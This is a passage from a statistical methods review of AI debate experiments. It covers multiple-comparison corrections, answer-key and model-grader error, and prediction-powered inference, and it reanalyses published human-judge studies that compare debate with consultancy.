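- The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/5. The fourth, 0.030, is below 0.04, so four judges pass.

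Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Holm has more power, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits a broad search for judges worth studying further, but not a claim about one particular judge.

Some methods gain power by using the correlation between results from the same items. Arawjo recommends one of them, the Romano–Wolf procedure, for 30 or more items, but the gain is small. In simulations with binary data, the procedure identified the best condition as better than all the others 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% for Bonferroni.

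Confidence intervals also need correction for multiple comparisons. With five comparisons, the Šidák method raises each interval's confidence level from 95% to 99.0%, so the interval extends about 2.57 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This correction doesn't fix an inaccurate method of computing intervals. Arawjo compared eight prompts in pairs on repeated samples of 20 real test items. Even with the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals failed to contain the true difference about 90% of the time. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened only 0.6% of the time, but Arawjo could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of the 20-item samples, compared with 97% of samples with 80 items.

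The team also has to decide which tests to include when it corrects for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a named list of primary tests and labelled the rest exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. This is reasonable if the list was written before anyone saw the results. The best argument for having only one primary comparison is that it needs no correction.

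### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph reports an invented study with one primary comparison and two secondary ones.

The primary comparison was debate against consultancy, with Model A as judge, on 120 questions, each from a different story. Each question had one debate and two consultancies, one for each answer. Model A gave four verdicts per question and protocol, two in each answer order, at temperature 1. It was right in 379 of 480 verdicts after debate (79.0%) and 340 of 480 after consultancy (70.8%). With verdicts averaged within each question, the difference between debate and consultancy was 8.1 percentage points (95% paired *t* interval 1.3 to 15.0; sign-flip permutation test on 120 questions, p = 0.021). The interval includes effects below 5 points, the preregistered smallest effect of interest, so the data favour debate but do not establish that the benefit is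 large enough to matter. With two other judges, the difference was 3.1 points for Model B (−4.0 to 10.2; Holm-adjusted p = 0.78) and −0.8 points for Model C (−7.7 to 6.1; adjusted p = 0.82). The intervals for these judges are unadjusted and too wide to rule out a 5-point benefit. All results apply only to these three judges and one prompt per protocol. The published data include every verdict, with its question, transcript, answer order and judge.

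## Handling wrong answer keys and model-graded outcomes

The tests for comparing protocols treat every success or failure as correctly recorded. This is reasonable when the answer key is trusted, and the judge's errors are then the outcome under study. If a consultant persuades the judge to choose a wrong answer, that error is evidence of how consultancy performs and should stay in the data.

Scoring can go wrong when the answer key is wrong, or when there is no key because the judge writes a free-text answer, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed. In the second case, a team might use another model, a grader, to decide whether the judge's answer is right. The grader's mistakes are measurement error, which can hide a real protocol effect or create a false one.

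### Errors in the answer key

When an item has two candidate answers, a wrong key turns every right verdict into a failure and every wrong verdict into a success. The difference between protocols on that item keeps its size but changes sign. If a random share *e* of the keys are wrong and the true effect is *δ*, the expected measured effect is

(1 − *e*)*δ* − *eδ* = (1 − 2*e*)*δ*

Random errors in the answer key make a real effect look smaller, but on average they do not create an effect where none exists.

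Michael and colleagues estimated how good their key was from the debaters, who had read the stories. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked them to rate the keyed answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). About 10% of the ratings were a 3, meaning ambiguous, and 3% were lower. The team treated each ambiguous answer as half wrong and put the highest attainable accuracy at about 92.5%. (The rounded percentages give 92%.)

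If the missing 7.5% were random key error, 1 − 2*e* would be 0.85, and a true effect of 10 points would appear as 8.5. The variance would hardly change, because reversing the sign of a difference does not change its square, so detecting the effect would take 1/0.85² times as many items, or about 38% more. In the illustrative case with one judgment per transcript, that means roughly 340 items instead of 246. These calculations are not in the paper.

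The 7.5% may be too high. Judges were asked to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and debaters could sometimes guess that answer even when they disagreed with it. A judge who picks the marked answer is scored as correct even if the key is wrong. Michael and colleagues accept that the true ceiling may be higher, so the extra 38% is a cautious allowance. Dividing a measured effect by 0.85 does not make it more significant, because the standard error grows by the same factor.

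Key errors distort the comparison more when they favour one protocol. If debate is good at exposing the truth, it may help most on items where the key is wrong. Suppose it raises true accuracy by 10 points on correctly keyed items and by 40 points on the 7.5% with wrong keys. The measured effect is then 0.925 × 10 − 0.075 × 40, or 6.3 points, although the true average gain is 12.3.

The error analysis by Michael and colleagues shows a faint sign of this. They attributed 13% of the judges' errors in human debates and 4% in human consultancies to a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong keyed answer. Those percentages correspond to about 3 errors in 154 debates and 1 in 96 consultancies, far too few to establish a difference.

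Using separate items for each protocol adds another risk, because the answer keys can have different error rates. If the true accuracy is 80% under both protocols, but 5% of the debate keys and 10% of the consultancy keys are wrong, the measured accuracies are 77% and 74%. Debate's 3-point advantage comes entirely from the difference in key errors.

When the judge gives one verdict per protocol on shared items, an item where it chose the same answer both times contributes a difference of zero, whichever answer is correct. In the worked table of 100 items, people would therefore need to recheck the key for only the 20 discordant items to correct the protocol effect. The checkers should not know which protocol led to which answer. They also have to check discordant items whichever protocol was marked correct, because rechecking debate's failures alone could move the result only in debate's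 favour.

### When the grader treats the protocols differently

A grader can make two kinds of error at different rates. Its *sensitivity*, *q*<sub>1</sub>, is the share of right answers that it marks as right, and its *specificity*, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If the true accuracy is *θ*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected graded accuracy as

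(*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

When both error rates equal *e*, the multiplier is 1 − 2*e*, as for a faulty key. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the multiplier is 0.6, so a 10-point effect shrinks to 6 points. At these rates, measured accuracy is also too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

This shrinkage is expected only if the grader has the same error rates under both protocols. A judge who has just read a debate may write a longer answer with more quotations, and the grader may pass such answers more often even when they are wrong.

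*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of a model grader reversing the ranking of two models. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but grades from Mistral Large made it appear 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from −17.3 to −7.9. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on Gemma's answers and 1.38 on Qwen's, where 1 is no better than guessing.

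Lee and colleagues correct a graded accuracy by estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> from human labels and solving their formula for *θ*. In Fiedler's biology comparison, labeling only one model's answers and using the same error rates for both models moved the estimate further from the truth, to −33.0 points. A team comparing protocols therefore needs human labels from each protocol.

### Correcting the total with a human-labelled sample

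*Prediction-powered inference* uses a sample of human labels to correct a much larger set of model grades. For a comparison of debate and consultancy on 400 shared items, it works like this:

1. The grader marks the judge's answers on all 400 items under both protocols.
2. The team draws 50 items at random, and people mark both answers on each without seeing the grader's marks or knowing the protocol.
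3. For each protocol, the team subtracts the human accuracy on those 50 items from the graded accuracy on the same items. This estimates the grader's bias.
4. The team subtracts the bias from the graded accuracy on all 400 items.

With invented results, the calculation is:

| | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader, all 400 items | 78% | 66% | +12 points |
| Grader, 50 labelled items | 80% | 66% | +14 points |
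| People, same 50 items | 72% | 68% | +4 points |
| Estimated bias of the grader | +8 points | −2 points | +10 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 70% | 68% | +2 points |

Most of the apparent 12-point effect arose because the grader marked too many answers correct after debates and slightly too few after consultancies. If its grades differed between protocols on 35% of items, a test on the raw grades would give a standard error of 2.9 points and p < 0.001.

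The corrected effect is much less certain, because the estimate of the bias rests on only 50 items. Its variance is approximately

Var(*D*)/*N* + Var(*R*) × (1/*n* − 1/*N*)

Here *N* is 400 and *n* is 50. *D* is the difference between the protocols on one item as judged by people, and *R* is *D* minus the same difference as judged by the grader. Suppose people's verdicts differed between protocols on 18 of the 50 items, and the grader made 11 errors, each on a different item. Var(*D*) is then 0.37 and Var(*R*) is 0.21, so the standard error is 6.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about −11 to +15. The 50 human-labelled items alone would give a standard error of 8.6 points, and matching 6.8 without the grader would take nearly 80 such items.

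The correction is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as people label a random sample. If they label only the answers that look suspicious, the estimated bias will not apply to the rest. Arawjo also advises against using the labelled items to adjust the grader's prompt. Doing so would make the grader look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere, and the correction would be too small.

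A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. In an example from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, a weak model for predicting deforestation raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 35 to 40. A later version, PPI++, gives the grader a weight *λ*:

effect = human effect on the sample + *λ* × (graded effect on all items − graded effect on the sample)

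In the example, this is 4 + *λ*(12 − 14). Setting the weight *λ* to 1 gives the corrected effect of 2 points, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader and gives 4. The team estimates the best weight from the labelled items.

With few labels, that estimate is noisy. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the grader's scores and the human labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). The threshold is 0.28 with 15 labels and 0.14 with 50. The paper also finds that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow, because they use the same labels to set the weight and to measure the uncertainty. Arawjo's software adjusts for this and does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is partly a judgment call, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition.

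Fiedler tried PPI++ on the biology comparison with separate labels for each model. The estimate had the right sign but was too high, at +14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7). Using a second grader gave +13.7. Since both estimates were too high by a similar amount, the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma. Prediction-powered inference removes the grader's bias but doesn't correct for chance differences in which questions were labelled.

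### False positives at high agreement

Researchers often check a grader against a small set of human labels, report a high agreement coefficient and then run significance tests on the grader's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice using graders with various biases and no real difference between the conditions. Nine standard tests gave false positives in 15% to 17% of runs on average, instead of the intended 5%. Prediction-powered corrections lowered the rates to between 4% and 5%.

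On real scores from model graders, the uncorrected rates were between 57% and 97%, and the corrected rates were between 4% and 6%. The test was deliberately harsh because a different model graded each group, so any difference in strictness between graders looked like a difference between the groups. A team that uses one grader throughout should expect a smaller problem.

For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between the grader and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. This happens because agreement depends on random errors as well as bias. If a grader scores one condition too high by a fixed amount, reducing its random errors raises agreement but also makes the false difference easier to detect. For right-or-wrong grades, the risk fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but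 the false positive rate was still about 37% in some simulations with a kappa of 0.81.

In another example from Arawjo, six models graded 860 real student essays on four topics, and each essay's grade was the average of their scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, kappa between these grades and trained human raters was 0.66, or "substantial agreement" on a common scale. The raw model grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. But the human scores, which were available for all 860 essays, showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on being busy and underrated essays on distance learning.

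After correction with the 120 labelled essays, p was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labelled essays, and the corrected tests produced a false finding in 3.7% of the samples. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

Grader bias can also hide a real effect. In a simulated example, new instructions made a system's feedback better but shorter, and the grader gave higher grades to longer answers. The raw grades fell by 0.1 points on a 25-point scale, while the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.4 points, close to the true gain of 1.5. The agreement coefficient was 0.83.

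### How many human labels a grader can save

With unlimited model grades, the best possible correction makes each human label as informative as 1/(1 − *ρ*²) human labels used alone, where *ρ* here is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with right-or-wrong grades, unless it also models how the scores depend on the questions. They also prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated system is right, so such a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

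A grader can often agree with people and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of answers are right and a grader marks a random 90% of them as right, it agrees with people 82% of the time and has no average bias, but its grades carry no information about which answers are right. In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that right-or-wrong grades saved more than half of the human labels only when a leading model graded a much weaker one.

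The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than answering. For example, a grader that can read a story hidden from the judge may be far more accurate than the judge. The limit is likely to hold on questions that no available model can answer reliably, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

A grader also saves a smaller share of human labels when a study compares protocols on shared items. Suppose average accuracy is 77%, as in the worked table, and the grader errs at random on 5% of answers. For estimating accuracy under a single protocol, each human label is then worth 4.0 labels without a grader. For estimating the difference between protocols, it is worth only 2.6, because pairing cancels much of the variation between items but none of the grader's random errors. With the worked table's variance of 0.19, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 149 human-labelled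 items without a grader, 57 with this one, and 75 with one that halves the number needed. The floor of 15 labels keeps the correction reasonably reliable but does not give a study enough power.

When the number of model grades is limited, Arawjo uses the formula *n*/[1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*)] to calculate the equivalent number of human labels, where *n* is the number of human labels, *N* is the number of graded items, and *ρ* is the correlation between the model's grades and the human labels. If *ρ*² is 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 graded items are as informative as 47 human labels alone. Arawjo considers a grader worth using when *ρ*² is about 0.4 or higher, and not worth using when it is below 0.2.

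Better graders reduce the need for human labels but don't eliminate it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches this conclusion for model rankings, because even an accurate grader cannot reproduce every individual human preference. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to choose the numbers of human and model grades together to reach a target power. Kim's design assigns more of the human labels to the kinds of items where the grader predicts human verdicts poorly.

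## What the published experiments with human judges can show

Six papers published between 2022 and 2026 tested debate with human judges. Their main results range from no benefit to a gain of 28 points over people who judged without help, but most of the experiments were too small to detect a 10-point effect reliably.

Except where the text credits the researchers, the intervals, p-values and minimum detectable effects below are new calculations from the published counts and percentages. If judges are right in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of *n*<sub>1</sub> debates and *p*<sub>2</sub> of *n*<sub>2</sub> consultancies, the standard error of the difference is

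SE = √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub>]

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors. The formula treats every judgment as independent, so clustering can make the intervals too narrow.

### Null results from short debates

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Both experiments used stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each debater made one argument in the first experiment and could also reply once to the other debater in the second. According to Michael and colleagues, the judges could search the story for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly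 improve their accuracy.

A null result rules out only the effects outside its confidence interval. If judges were right 70% of the time with and without a debate, ruling out a 10-point benefit would take at least 162 independent judgments per condition, because the 95% confidence interval would then extend 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/162), or 10 points, on either side of zero. Ruling out a 5-point benefit would take 646. Both numbers would be higher if some judgments shared a question or a judge. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show whether short debates have no effect or a modest one.

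Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their experiment succeeded where these did not. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater could never count on having the last word. Their judges could ask questions, and they saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, whereas a judge who has skimmed the story has less to learn from a debate. These explanations are plausible, but a null result in 2022 and a significant one in 2023 do not show that the two designs had different effects.

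### A result one verdict from the threshold

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. The judge decided when to end each session and lost a few points for every extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, and the paper reports p = 0.04 from a test of proportions.

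Counts of 130 correct verdicts out of 154 and 71 out of 96 reproduce this result. The test pools the two protocols, which gives an overall accuracy of 201/250, or 80.4%. The standard error of the difference is √[0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)], or 5.2 points. The observed difference of 10.5 points is 2.03 standard errors, so p is 0.043.

If the judge had been wrong in one more debate, the accuracy would still have rounded to 84%, but p would have been 0.059. A continuity correction, which some software applies by default, gives p = 0.063 on the original counts. An appendix table in the paper lists 155 human debates, one more than the paper's other total. Including that debate would give p = 0.040 if the judge was right and 0.056 if the judge was wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from almost exactly zero to 20.9 percentage points.

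A p-value of 0.059 is nearly as much evidence as one of 0.043, so none of this makes the finding wrong. The larger problem is that the study was small. It had about 46% power to detect a true gap of 10 points, and its minimum detectable effect was 15 points. Reaching 80% power would have taken 257 independent judgments per protocol, as shown in the earlier example with these two accuracies. At the study's actual size, only an observed difference of about 10 points or more could be significant. If the true effect were 5 points, significant results from this design would average about 13 points.

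Choosing the consultant's side at random added some noise. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so accuracy was about 60% when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. An overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% when the consultant argued for the right answer. In 96 random assignments, the number of consultants arguing for the wrong answer can easily be five above or below the expected 48. A difference of five would shift average accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is enough to move p across 0.05.

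The same people also judged debates and consultancies by GPT-4. They were right after 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The difference of −2 points has an interval from −15 to +10, so a 10-point benefit from debate remains possible there too.

Michael and colleagues also argue that more skilled debaters make debate work better and consultancy work worse, since judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. Each difference is about 6 points, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.32. A direct test compares debate's advantage over consultancy when the experts are human (10.5 points) to its advantage when they are GPT-4 (−2.1 points). The gap of 12.6 points has a standard error of 8.3 and a p-value of 0.13. The trend is in the direction supporters of debate would hope for, but this experiment doesn't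 establish it.

### Shared stories, unequal judges and a late baseline

The test of proportions assumes 250 independent verdicts. Dividing the totals by the averages in the paper's appendix gives about 54 stories and 107 questions for the human debates, and 51 stories and 61 questions for the human consultancies. If some stories were easy and others hard, verdicts within a story would vary less than verdicts overall. Michael and colleagues found that the variance in debates was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and in consultancies it was 0.19 and 0.20. Neither comparison suggests that the story mattered much.

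But with two or three verdicts per story, this check could easily miss a small correlation. A correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same story would raise p from 0.043 to about 0.056.

The judges also differed in skill, and the mix of judges changed between conditions. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a logistic mixed model that gave each judge a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each type of session (random slopes). The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant, with p = 0.0487. The coefficients correspond to accuracies of 86% and 75% for a typical judge, so the estimated effect did not shrink. But the model has no terms for stories, questions or debaters. The appendix allows for stories and judges separately, and allowing for both at once would probably put p slightly above 0.05.

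Neither check can correct for the order in which the team collected the data. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June. Judges learned the correct answer after every session and discussed their mistakes in feedback meetings, so they had months of practice with debates before they judged a consultancy. That general experience may have helped them in the later consultancies, which would make debate's advantage look too small. But they may also have done worse because they lacked practice with consultancy itself, which would make the advantage look too large. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect was stronger.

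### Nearly a thousand judgments on 47 questions

Khan and colleagues collected far more judgments from people who had no part in the research. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with one another and for explaining their verdicts well. Each judge received a batch of 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo served as both debater and consultant. Judges read a finished transcript in the static protocols and could question the debaters or consultant between rounds in the interactive ones. The main test produced 953 judgments, and debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048).

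Judges made 161 errors, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. These figures fit an even split of about 238 judgments for each of the four protocols. Judges were 88% accurate in both static and interactive debate. If the p-values come from ordinary tests of proportions, they correspond to accuracy gaps between debate and consultancy of about 11.5 points for the static protocols and 6.5 for the interactive ones. Those gaps imply an average consultancy accuracy of 79%, close to the 78% that the error rate gives, so tests that treat every judgment as independent come close to reproducing the published results.

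But each question received about five judgments under each protocol, and each judge gave about eleven. Because the protocols share questions and judges, this reduces precision only if debate helps on some questions, or helps some judges, more than others. The variance then grows by a factor of roughly

1 + 4.1*ρ*<sub>question</sub> + 10.3*ρ*<sub>judge</sub>

where each *ρ* is the extra correlation between two judgments that share a question or a judge and also share a protocol. The table applies this factor to the published p-values.

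| *ρ* for questions | *ρ* for judges | Variance factor | p, static | p, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The p-value for the static result stays below 0.05 in every row. Raising it above 0.05 would take a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.02 for the interactive result.

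Voting results in the same paper suggest that the correlation between verdicts on the same question is small, at least in debate. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judges' verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If judges had all failed on the same 12% of questions, accuracy would have stayed at 88%. The observed accuracy is much closer to the 98.6% that a simple majority of five would reach if every question had the same 88% chance of a right verdict.

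Less is certain about how much individual judges differ. Khan and colleagues report that individual accuracy varied much more in consultancy than in debate, mainly when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Some people may be better than others at resisting a misleading consultant, but each judge saw only about eleven such consultancies. At an accuracy near 60%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

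The team's preparatory work is better evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of 47 questions. Over five weeks, the team ran seven smaller experiments, each on new questions, and six of them included both protocols. Debate did better in all six. If the protocols were equally good, one or the other would win all six about 3% of the time. The judges came from the same pool throughout and the team kept changing its prompts, so the six are not clean replications, but they cover another 128 questions.

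The paper also compares debate's 88% with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% comes from a separate experiment with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. People guessing without the story probably tend to pick the same answer to a given question, so those judgments carry much less information than 480 independent ones would. If the correlation between judgments on the same question were 0.3, the interval around 60% would extend about 11 points either way. The 28-point gap is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, although much of the gap reflects the quotations that debate judges saw from the hidden story.

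### Sixty-eight people with strong beliefs

Unlike the judges in these reading experiments, those in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had opinions about the questions. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. All 68 judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued the cases with access to reference sources. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of argument.

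After removing low-quality work, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. They report averages of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per participant, which implies that about 51 people judged debates and all 68 judged consultancies. The sessions drew on 121 claims, so each claim came up three or four times under each protocol.

Judges were right after 314 debates (70.1%) and 269 consultancies (60.0%). The difference is 10.0 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 16.3 and a p-value of 0.002. Judges' first verdicts were already slightly more accurate in debates (63.2%) than in consultancies (61.4%), but a regression that adjusts for them reduces the effect only to 9.5 points. By chance, the consultant argued for the wrong answer in 230 of the 448 consultancies. Giving equal weight to consultancies with right and wrong consultants raises consultancy's accuracy to 60.7%, which also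 changes the difference little.

Clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 2.6 before the difference in final accuracy stopped being statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.1 for claims and 0.02 for participants, as in the third row of the table for Khan and colleagues, the factor is only 1.4 and p is about 0.007. With 0.1 for both, p is about 0.02. The paper's mixed models include a random effect for each participant but none for the claims, and they include no variation in the effect of debate between participants.

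The results for separate groups are weaker. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 among sceptics. Only the first is significant, but their own test of whether belief changes the effect gives p = 0.13. They also report p < 0.01 for a 1.3-point fall in accuracy after consultancy, but the published percentages imply that 79 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong, and a paired test of those counts gives p ≈ 0.6.

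### One comparison with three possible answers

Carro and colleagues had each person judge only once. Participants recruited online chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate condition (p = .028) and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among the 80 in the consultancy condition (p = 1.0).

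In the debate condition, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.003. The published p-value of 0.028 is larger because the researchers corrected for the other tests in the paper. In consultancy, 16 people moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it, and the interval for the change runs from −17 to +12 points. The evidence that people improved after reading a debate is fairly strong, but the consultancy result is also compatible with a sizeable improvement.

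Whether debate beat consultancy depends on how one compares them:

| Analysis | Debate's advantage | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6.0 to 23.8 | 0.25 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first answer | 12.4 points | −1.8 to 26.6 | 0.09 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 1.6 to 36.0 | 0.03 |

The analyses disagree because the debate group started 10 points lower, partly because only 51% of its members held the correct general belief about their topic, compared with 60% of the consultancy group. Comparing final accuracies does not adjust for this gap, while comparing changes adjusts for all of it. The full adjustment is too large because a person's first answer only partly predicts the last one, and a group that starts low by chance will tend to recover. The regression adjusts only for the part of the gap that the first answers predict in the final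 ones, so 12.4 points is the most defensible estimate.

To compare protocols, Carro and colleagues specify Fisher's exact test on final answers and the Mann–Whitney rank test on each person's change. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.29 for the debate and consultancy counts, and the Mann–Whitney test gives about 0.04. Correcting for just these two tests would raise the smaller p-value to 0.08.

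The study's power analysis was designed for the interaction between protocol and prior belief, not this comparison, and gave a minimum of 200 people across ten groups. With 92 people in one protocol and 80 in the other, the minimum detectable difference in final accuracy is 21 points, and the power to detect a 10-point difference is about 26%. Detecting a 10-point difference around 50% accuracy would take 393 people per protocol.

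The paper contains more data on debate than its main comparison uses. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with language models. Their sizes, inferred from the reported percentages, were 127 and 105. Carro and colleagues treat the answers given before any discussion as independent, so it is reasonable to add these groups to the original 92 people. Of the combined 324, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards, a gain of 10.2 points with an interval from 4.8 to 15.6.

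This estimate is smaller than the published 16.3 points but more convincing, because the larger group started close to 50% and so was not recovering from an unusually poor start. The advantage in final accuracy over the 80 consultancies is 9.9 points (p = 0.11). Extra debate judges barely reduce the uncertainty in this comparison, since most of it comes from the small consultancy group.

### Losing fewer right answers

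Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both recorded verdicts before and after, so their data distinguish the people who started wrong from those who started right. The table uses all 324 debate judges from Carro et al.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
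| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected mistaken people about as often as debate did. Debate had the advantage because far fewer people who were right to begin with changed their minds than under consultancy. Rahman and colleagues point out this pattern in their own data, and it also appears in the other study, which used different material and models.

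The pattern arises from consultants arguing for the false answer, who accounted for 71 of the 85 right answers that judges lost in the COVID-19 consultancies. This is the known weakness of a baseline that makes half of all consultants argue for a falsehood, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether debate beats ordinary advice.

The comparison with a judge's own first answer does not have this weakness. Debate raised accuracy by 10.2 points in the data from Carro and colleagues and by 6.9 points in the data from Rahman and colleagues. The interval for the Rahman data is 2.2 to 11.6 points before allowing for clustering. Some of the gain may come from judges reading relevant facts, which a neutral summary could also supply.

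### The experiments taken together

The next table lists every comparison of final accuracy between debate and consultancy. It omits the 2022 experiments because consultancy did not yet exist as a baseline. The last two columns use assumed correlations of 0.1 between judgments that share a question, claim or story and 0.02 between judgments by the same person. The figures for Khan and colleagues use the estimated 238 judgments per protocol.

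| Comparison | Debates, consultancies | Difference | 95% interval, independent | 95% interval, clustered | Minimum detectable effect, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 154, 96 | +10.5 | 0.0 to 20.9 | −1.1 to 22.0 | 17 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 87, 76 | −2.1 | −14.6 to 10.4 | −15.4 to 11.2 | 19 |
| Khan and colleagues, static | 238, 238 | +11.5 | 4.7 to 18.3 | 2.9 to 20.1 | 12 |
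| Khan and colleagues, interactive | 238, 238 | +6.5 | 0.1 to 12.9 | −1.7 to 14.7 | 12 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448, 448 | +10.0 | 3.8 to 16.3 | 2.7 to 17.4 | 11 |
| Carro and colleagues | 92, 80 | +8.9 | −6.0 to 23.8 | −6.0 to 23.8 | 21 |

Five of the six differences favour debate, and all six intervals overlap. The average, weighted towards the more precise comparisons, is about 8 points, with an interval from roughly 4 to 13. It counts the two comparisons by Khan and colleagues as one because they share questions and judges. This is good evidence that people judge more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy with an assigned side, and it is stronger than the evidence from any single experiment. The average would be too high if other researchers ran similar comparisons, found no difference and did not publish.

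An effect of 8 points also explains why the individual results look inconsistent. It is smaller than the minimum detectable effect of every comparison in the table, so we would expect a mix of significant and non-significant results even if debate worked equally well each time. The intervals are equally compatible with an effect that varies between science-fiction stories, medical claims and questions about technology, but three kinds of material are too few to measure that variation.

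A new study would need about 444 independent judgments per protocol to have 80% power to distinguish accuracies of 80% and 72%. Only Rahman and colleagues collected that many judgments, but these came from 68 people and so may not be independent.

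## What the published experiments with model judges can show

The best-known debate experiments with model judges date from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all the judges they used, including GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the reported accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge a debate. The experiments' designs still matter because later experiments copy them.

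Model verdicts cost little to collect, so these studies usually have enough of them, but they have too few questions, too few different judges and, when debate is used in training, too few training runs. The intervals, p-values, reconstructed counts and minimum detectable effects below are again new calculations from published figures, unless the text credits the researchers.

### Debate against an assigned consultant

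Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 400 questions from the training set of QuALITY without seeing the stories. It was right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% with no help.

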